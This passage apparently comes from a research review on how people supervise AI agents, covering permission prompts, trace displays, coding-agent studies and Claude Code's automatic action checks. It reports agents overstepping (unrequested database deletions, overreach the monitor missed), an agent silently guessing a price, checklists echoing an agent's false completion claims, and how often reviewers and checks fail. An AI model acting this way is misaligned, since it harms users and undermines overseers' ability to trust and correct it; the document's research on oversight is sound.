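The students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. Because they were happy for the agent to search files without asking, these results support setting permissions separately for each type of action.

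Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases in which people think an agent did good work but regret that it acted without their authorisation. One student had told the agent to send an email but still thought a person should review it before it was sent. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file, though the schedule was useful.

The researchers identified regret from written comments rather than measuring it on a scale. When asked about the most confusing or risky part of the task, all twenty students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them. This shows that they agreed on the weak point, but not how much it bothered them. The email was also rated least successful, so the quality of the work may explain some of the lost trust.

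Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. Their main evidence is that the assignment check had the highest stakes but did not reduce trust. But in that task the agent only gave advice and submitted nothing, so the comparison may simply show that people want more say over actions than over advice. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways.

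Wanting an agent to ask before acting is also different from wanting to supervise it or verify its work. Students did not report a significantly greater need to do either for the email than for the other tasks.

### Checking the record afterwards

Many people would rather leave an agent to work and look at the result later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) investigated what record of the agent's steps would help these people. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

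In the opening study, participants ran the agent themselves and saw its usual record, which consisted of the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. They could edit the plan, and the agent asked before taking irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. A permission prompt for irreversible actions would not catch this kind of error, because guessing a price changes nothing outside the agent's answer.

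Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three shorter displays on tasks the agent had already finished. People recognised a wrong answer in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap.

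People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". As with the currency plan, a sensible sequence of steps can contain an error that the steps are not detailed enough to show, such as misreading the price on the right website.

For the last study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the evidence for each item. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the usual record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

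| | Usual record | Record with list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The list did not help people catch more errors. It may have helped them catch errors faster, though the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. More worryingly, people using the list were about as sure when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. With the usual record, they were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted, so their doubts were a useful signal. People accepted only eleven wrong answers with each display, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

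Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were misleading. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported completing it. Such a checklist repeats the agent's mistakes while looking like an independent check.

### Stated trust, reliance and correct reliance

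In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers reviewed an agent's work that contained planted defects. The paper distinguishes how well people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with the defect. Comparing the other four studies similarly requires separating stated trust and reliance from correct reliance, which means accepting an agent's work when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong.

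| Study | Stated trust | Reliance | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Questionnaire after the chat | Whether people edited out private facts | Partly: whether they removed at least one leaked fact |
| He and colleagues | Yes or no for each plan and execution, and a questionnaire | Edits to plans and changes to actions | Partly: whether the final result was correct |
| Pochampally and colleagues | One rating per task | Not measured | Not measured |
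| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Not measured; people rated confidence in their own judgement | Whether people accepted the answer | Whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones |

He and colleagues base their calibrated trust score on what people said rather than on how they acted. People with the fully automatic agent could distrust a plan but could not stop it. Correct results don't purely measure reliance either, because a person may rightly distrust a plan and then fail to repair it.

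The last Magentic-UI study has the clearest measure of correct reliance because it counts both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones as errors. Someone who rejected every answer would catch all the wrong ones but be right only half the time. However, the researchers had asked participants to look for mistakes, and half of the answers contained one. People who use a mostly reliable agent at work would have less reason to look closely, so they may catch a smaller share of its errors.

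The sessions were all too short to show what happens once requests become routine. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant described paying less attention to permission requests as they became familiar. If that is common, risk-contingent confirmation could protect people better over months of use than approval of every message, even though it showed no clear advantage across five messages.

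## Programmers' output and understanding with coding assistants and agents

Programming is a good setting for measuring how automation affects what people produce and how well they understand it. Researchers can run a finished program to see whether it works, then ask the programmer to explain or change it.

Programmers use two main kinds of AI tool. A copilot suggests code and answers questions, but the programmer decides what to use and runs the program. A coding agent edits files, runs the program and fixes errors by itself.

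### The same students with a copilot and an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent. The twenty participants were students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, working on two similar tasks. Some collected and analysed data from the web, such as house sales in a Hawaiian town. Others fixed a bug in a large existing program or added a feature, such as a dark mode for charts. The researchers chose data and bug tasks that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

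| Measure | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| User effort per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Twelve students reached a correct solution with the agent and five with the copilot, a significant difference (p = 0.02). No student solved either data problem with the copilot. Part of the agent's advantage came from setup, because copilot users had to install the right software before they could run anything, which took one student about eight minutes.

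The halving of effort is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues measured effort differently for each tool. For the copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish. For the agent, they counted only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, when the student read its output and wrote the next request. This left out about fifteen minutes when the agent was working, even if the student was watching, and any checking the student did after the agent's last action, because no new request followed.

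Counting the agent's working time, students took slightly longer with the agent than with the copilot. The agent therefore gave them spare time but did not produce a correct solution sooner. A programmer could use that time for other work, but would then no longer be watching the agent. These students had nothing else to do, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

The times also cover only correct solutions. If the five students who succeeded with the copilot were unusually skilled or had easier tasks, the comparison makes the copilot look faster than it would be for all students. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, but some of their results are unfavorable to the agent. Students reported less mental load with the agent and felt able to do new things, but they were no more satisfied and tended to prefer keeping Copilot.

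Just over half of the students said they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's (p = 0.07 for the ratings overall). One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. The study did not test whether they actually understood the code.

### Twelve questions about a game

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* by asking 54 computer science students to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

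Half of the students had an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the changes. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the game themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students had up to 50 minutes and did not know they would be asked questions afterward.

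The agent group finished faster and built more accurate games. Each student then answered twelve questions that another AI model had tailored to their own code. The last row of the table is calculated from the four published scores.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
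| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |
| Average | 67% | 84% |

The overall loss of comprehension is large, with Cohen's *d* above 0.80 (p < 0.002). But about half of it comes from the question about which of two equivalent snippets the agent chose, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Someone can understand the code without remembering that choice. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 11.

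The question about a function's purpose is better evidence, because a student who cannot say what a function does has missed something important. The groups scored almost the same on questions about the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent group still understood how the website behaved.

Before the task, students took a short test of their web programming knowledge. In the chatbot group, those who knew more built more accurate games. In the agent group, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the game but still predicted comprehension, so the games were a poor guide to which students understood their code.

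### Extending the game without the agent

Students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. They could all use the chatbot, but not the agent.

The agent group scored 3.8 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). Its students had also started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the first game, the chatbot group scored higher.

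The researchers used a statistical model to split the difference into parts. Positive numbers favour the agent group.

| Source of the difference | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate first game | +17.7 | 5.0 to 30.4 |
| Lower comprehension | −20.4 | −34.0 to −6.9 |
| Everything else | +6.5 | −18.4 to 31.4 |
| Total | +3.8 | −16.3 to 23.9 |

Without the benefit of a better first game, the other two parts add up to a disadvantage of about 14 points. This estimate is rough because the interval for "everything else" is very wide.

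Controlling for the quality of the first game also creates a problem, because it may match strong programmers in the chatbot group with average ones in the agent group. A chatbot user who built an excellent game was probably a good programmer, but an agent user of almost any skill level could have built an equally good one. The model controls for knowledge test scores, but twelve multiple-choice questions can't measure every part of programming skill.

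The unadjusted result matters more to someone deciding whether to use an agent on a small project, because the better code is part of what the agent provides. By that result, students using an agent built a better game and were about as able to extend it. The adjusted result matters more to someone who inherits code of a given quality and wants to know whether having written it would help.

### Accepting changes without looking

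Balepur and colleagues also examined how students in the agent group handled the agent's edits. If a student sent a new request without responding to the last edit, the system accepted that edit automatically. Many students used more than one approach, so they appear in more than one row.

| What students did with edits | Students | Comprehension | Earlier knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the system accept them automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
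| Rejected or changed them | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students who accepted edits automatically understood their code least. They also knew least beforehand, but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. However, students chose how to review, and those who cared more about the code may have both checked it more carefully and remembered it better. The groups at either end also had only six and seven students, so the result justifies an experiment on automatic acceptance but doesn't show that it causes poor understanding.

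Students who carefully reviewed and accepted changes file by file still scored below the chatbot group's average of 84 per cent, so review did not fully replace writing code. This fits the box experiment of the 1990s, in which people recovered better from a failure if they had helped carry out the actions.

Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings predicted scores on the questions. Students still preferred the agent to the chatbot for future work. One saw the chatbot's value for learning but questioned why anyone should learn all this if an AI could do the building.

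### How like the older measures are these?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that coding agents push programmers out of the loop, so they are less aware of the code they are supposed to review. The questions about the game are close to a test of situation awareness, because they covered perceiving (what was in the code), understanding (what a piece of code was for) and anticipating (what a change would do). The agent group did worse on perceiving and understanding but not measurably worse on anticipating.

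The similarity is limited because a program does not change until someone edits it, while a patient's blood pressure can fall when a nurse looks elsewhere. A programmer who has forgotten what a function does can usually open the file and read it. Forgetting is more serious if the program is already in use and has just broken, or if it is too long to reread. The students' games were short, with the main file averaging 125 lines in the agent group and 83 in the chatbot group.

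The students were also questioned after the work, so it's unclear whether they lost track of the code as the agent changed it or had never followed it. In a survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when they worked with AI. They also switched between tasks more, which could be part of the reason.

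The extension task resembles a test of return-to-manual performance, because students had to continue after the experimenters removed the automation. In the older experiments, however, people usually took over the same kind of situation whatever automation they had used before. Here, students who had used the agent took over better code than the other students, so differences in how the groups performed could be partly due to the code.

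The work was not fully manual either. The chatbot group had already practised with the chatbot for up to 50 minutes, while the agent group had a five-minute warm-up, which may have lowered the agent group's scores. More importantly, the agent did not fail. Students knew it was gone and what they had to add, so the task did not test whether they would notice a mistake.

### Finding planted errors

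*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested error detection more directly, although with a chat assistant instead of an agent. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with the assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each program the participant had written and five in an unfamiliar solution to the third problem.

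| Measure | Written by hand | Written with assistant | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

The assistant saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. But people also missed about one more error for every three programs. With four errors in each program, the assistant would save time overall only if each missed error led to less than about 28 minutes of lost time. With fewer errors in each program, the assistant would compare more favorably.

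People understood code they had written with an assistant much better than code they had never seen, so they learned something from prompting and checking. Those who copied more of the assistant's code or pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find errors. A programmer who hands the whole job to an agent may understand the result little better than unfamiliar code, but the experiment did not test this.

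The method may exaggerate the benefit of writing by hand. Oertel and colleagues planted the errors after people had finished their programs, so anyone who remembered the original could spot what had changed. Participants said they had used memory to find 59 per cent of the errors they caught in handwritten code, compared with 34 per cent of those they caught in assisted code. An agent's own mistake is in the code from the start, so remembering the code would not reveal it.

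Not every experiment finds a loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had fifteen graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program of 3,818 lines. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, while their comprehension did not change significantly (p = 0.59). But they all worked without Copilot first, so they knew the program better by the time they used it, which could have hidden a loss. After writing code, students with higher comprehension went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those with lower comprehension.

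### Learning a new skill

Understanding one program is different from learning a skill for writing the next one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, an add-on for handling several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz they had known about in advance, without using AI.

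The AI group scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent (*d* = 0.74, p = 0.01). It finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. Some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it might have saved.

The biggest gap was on debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when an agent gets something wrong. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, people without AI met an average of three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group. Anthropic, which published an account of the experiment, suggests that people learned to debug by working through those errors. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not control how many errors each person met.

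Within the AI group, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
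| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, and they were faster than average. Those who delegated everything finished fastest, while those who relied on the assistant to fix errors were slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the two who scored 86 per cent may simply have been good learners. Researchers would have to assign people to ask for explanations to find out whether doing so protects learning.

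This outcome has no close equivalent in the laboratory experiments on older automation, which trained people to do the task and then tested how well they resumed it. Shen and Tamkin instead tested whether people acquire the skill at all. Bainbridge had this concern about the operators who would succeed those of 1983, because the newcomers would not have learned their work on manual plants.

A quiz straight after a task is a weak measure of lasting skill. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested 55 students immediately after a programming task and again two days later. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than those with an ordinary web search, scoring 89 per cent against 69. But they remembered less about the work, immediately (41 per cent against 53) and after 48 hours (39 against 52). The gap barely changed, so the ChatGPT group seems to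 have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten it faster.

The longest study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), is observational. It used practice records to follow 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two elite international contests. Struggling programmers may turn to AI more often, so the slower progress could be a cause of AI use as well as a result.

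### Which part of the automation matters?

None of these experiments compared several levels of automation while keeping the tool the same. Balepur's agent could edit files and see the student's code, and the chatbot could do neither. Students with the chatbot also had to type the program themselves. Any of these differences could explain the gap in comprehension.

Students using the same agent worked at different levels on the 1978 scale. When a student clicked "accept", the agent was at level 5, acting with approval. When a student sent another request and the edit went through automatically, the agent was closer to level 6, acting unless the person objects. OpenHands usually worked at level 7, making changes and reporting them afterwards. A better test would give everyone the same agent and randomly assign people to approve each edit, approve only the plan or see only the result. Comparing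 them with a group working by hand would show whether any of these arrangements preserved full understanding.

Most of the results also come from students and junior programmers doing tasks of less than an hour. The two agents ran on models from early 2025, and current agents would probably complete most of these tasks with little help, so the figures for correct solutions are out of date. The effect of better models on comprehension is less clear. Users who rarely have to correct an agent have less reason to read its code, but shorter, clearer code might leave them with less to understand. In Balepur's agent group, students with shorter programs understood them better.

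Experienced programmers may also lose less, because they already know how to debug and can recognise common patterns in code they did not write. But they work on much larger programs over months, and no experiment here followed them long enough to see how their understanding or approval habits changed.

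## How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic has records from months of use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users choose how much the agent may do without asking, so the records show which levels of automation people choose outside experiments and how their choices change with experience.

### From approving every action to approving none

Claude Code's settings determine which actions trigger a permission prompt. The table lists five settings, roughly from most approval required to least, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

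| Setting | What the agent does without asking | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | Most other commands |
| Plan | Reads files and explores, but normally cannot edit the project | The plan, before any edits |
| Auto | Nearly everything that a second AI model does not block | Very little |
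| Bypass | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

Manual mode is level 5 on the 1978 scale, because the agent acts if the user approves. Auto and bypass modes are both close to level 7, where the machine acts and reports afterwards. The scale doesn't distinguish between them because it doesn't account for a second machine that checks the first. Of the five user roles, the user moves from approver towards observer when switching from manual to either mode.

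The plan setting is hard to rank because users who approve a plan then choose whether to approve each edit or let the agent work under automatic checks. Two people who approve the same plan may therefore supervise the work very differently. A sixth setting, meant for automated scripts, does not fit on the scale. With this setting, the agent never asks for permission but can use only tools that someone has approved in advance, so it may have less freedom than an agent that asks about everything.

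Claude Code used to require manual approval of actions by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checks the default on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's earlier records therefore cover people who began by approving actions and had to choose to stop.

### What changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

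Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

Anthropic concludes that users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company calls this a form of active monitoring.

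The two trends fit that account, but interruptions could also rise without any increase in vigilance. A person who approves actions one by one can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, which does not count as an interruption. For example, a new user might see four prompts in each of 100 turns, reject 3 per cent of the 400 prompts and interrupt five turns, making 17 interventions in total. If the same user then switches to full auto-approval and interrupts nine of the next 100 turns, the interruption rate nearly doubles even though total interventions fall from 17 to nine.

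Longer turns would have a similar effect. A user who interrupts 5 per cent of 45-second turns interrupts once for every 15 minutes of the agent's work, as does a user who interrupts 9 per cent of 81-second turns. Anthropic did not report how turn length varies with user experience, though it acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

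The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced, who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February, had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much each person changed.

### How long the agent runs

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

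The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, although run time is only a rough measure of autonomy. The median and the longest turns also need different supervision. A person can easily watch an agent for 45 seconds, but someone who starts a 45-minute job will probably do something else while it runs.

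Independent researchers have checked some of these figures. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69 per cent of the data came from Claude Code, and the comparison below uses only that part.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
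| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote |
| More common | The agent stopping to ask | The user interrupting |

Both sets of logs show many short turns and a few very long ones, but they differ on whether Claude Code or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns. Different users or definitions could explain the difference. The balance may also have shifted since then, because the auto setting encourages Claude Code to keep working without asking.

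Interruptions are only a small part of supervision. In the open-source logs, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the code. The logs don't show how many faults users missed.

### Harder tasks and a score for autonomy

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It could see individual actions but not whole sessions, so it used Claude to assess from the context whether a person was involved. It found apparent human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

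Both figures are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but some that found involvement were wrong. If these errors were more common on one kind of task, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 20 points. A company may also review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see.

People seem to be less involved in tasks where an agent has more steps to get wrong. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

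For a finer measure, Claude rated almost a million actions for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
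| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Checking that a system is running | 8.0 | 1.1 |

The most autonomous actions in the table are the least risky, which supports scoring autonomy separately from risk.

The scores are rough, although they are reported with decimals. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each point on the scale and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it treats the scores as comparisons between actions. Some of the actions may have been simulated, and Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

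A single score also combines deciding what to do with deciding how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separated the two in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with about eight when people made most of the execution decisions and 16 when they left most of the planning to the agent.

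These figures are closer to the four-stage profile than the 1-to-10 score is, because they show which part of the job people hand over. But they count trivial and dangerous decisions equally, as does the share of actions that need approval.

### One dangerous command

The logs record what people approved but not what they should have rejected. To measure that, Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

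A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in a workspace built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also ran its automatic check on the same commands.

Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the check stopped 937 (89 per cent).

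| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. At their usual rate of 13.6 per cent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. The shortfall suggests that people and the check tend to miss the same commands, so a person who reads prompts as the testers did would be a weak backup.

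Early in a session, testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5 per cent, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue.

Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, though, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands or not cared what happened in the test workspace. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Those who clicked through fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

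### How much weight can the test bear?

Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify a new default, so an independent replication would be useful. The study's design also has more specific weaknesses.

The workspace was artificial. Unlike programmers on a real project, the testers didn't know which files mattered and had only their pay at stake, not their own work. They might have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, but 13.6 per cent is probably a poor estimate of how often programmers would approve the deletion of their own database.

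Anthropic also did not say how many different commands the test used. If there were only a few, a thousand testers would still show reliably how people respond to them, but the check's 89 per cent would depend on those few cases, so it would be less precise than the result for people.

Anthropic also did not report the rate of false alarms for this test. That rate matters because a check that blocked every action would stop all the dangerous ones but be useless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check stops 89 per cent of those, it would stop 89 dangerous actions in every 100,000 actions. It would also raise about 400 false alarms if it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, or about 4,000 if it blocked 4 per cent.

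Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode's check on the agent's actions blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully reviews every action might lose protection by switching to auto mode, and that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

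The August comparison therefore shows that the check does better than people's typical clicking through approval requests, but not that it does better than careful reading. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

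Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic checks in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Anthropic used a model to check these sessions for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model detected such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic checks.

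Users chose their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the rate of harm depends partly on how many harmless sessions are flagged. For example, serious harm might occur in six of 10,000 sessions under each setting. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all those with serious harm, the rates would be 6 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two settings were equally safe. The comparison would be more convincing if it used the rate of harm across all sessions, or if Anthropic had assigned the settings at random.

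The same problem affects its evidence on output. Among business customers that adopted automatic checks, users submitted about 25 per cent more code changes for review, but more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the checks.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

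A plan is easier to connect to what the user wants, and it comes at a natural point to stop and think. But the two rates measure different decisions. Users who reject a plan are usually telling the agent what to change. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the plan was dangerous, or that the user would have noticed if it were. In the earlier experiment with everyday tasks, people trusted most of the flawed plans.

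A 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that reviewers are complacent. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9 per cent.

In Anthropic's data, 62 per cent of users had also turned off at least some approval prompts, either by using the bypass setting or by telling the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the bypass setting on, although Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. The approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see.

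### An independent test with a different result

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

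One group decided whether to approve each action, and another had an AI model review the actions. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The group that set rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. The group that reviewed each action itself blocked roughly 60 per cent, which was 20.1 percentage points more than the group that set rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The AI model blocked roughly 54 per cent, or 14.5 points more than the group that set rules (3.2 to 25.8). People who reviewed each action therefore did at least about as well as the AI model.

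Yan's task was easier for people than Anthropic's. Anyone could recognise the consequences of the actions, more than a third of the actions were wrong, and participants had practised judging examples. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Yan also used a different automatic check, so the two experiments' results can differ without conflicting. Together they suggest that people can review individual actions when the actions are few, understandable and often wrong, which is rarely true of a coding agent's commands.

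The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but was more likely to approve unrequested actions, which also complicates the idea that fewer prompts lead to better attention. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the time. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

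### Active monitoring or eroding oversight?

Anthropic's February account is fairly optimistic about experienced users. Mitchell and colleagues are much less optimistic, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to agents, saying that when the machine does most of the work, people lose the attention, understanding and skill they need to supervise it.

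They add a step with no close equivalent in Bainbridge's argument. AI companies may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next mistake harder to notice. The concern is reasonable, but they present this feedback loop as a possibility, not something anyone has measured in a coding agent.

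Part of their evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers that shares an author, Passi, with their paper. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although tests cover only what someone thought to test.

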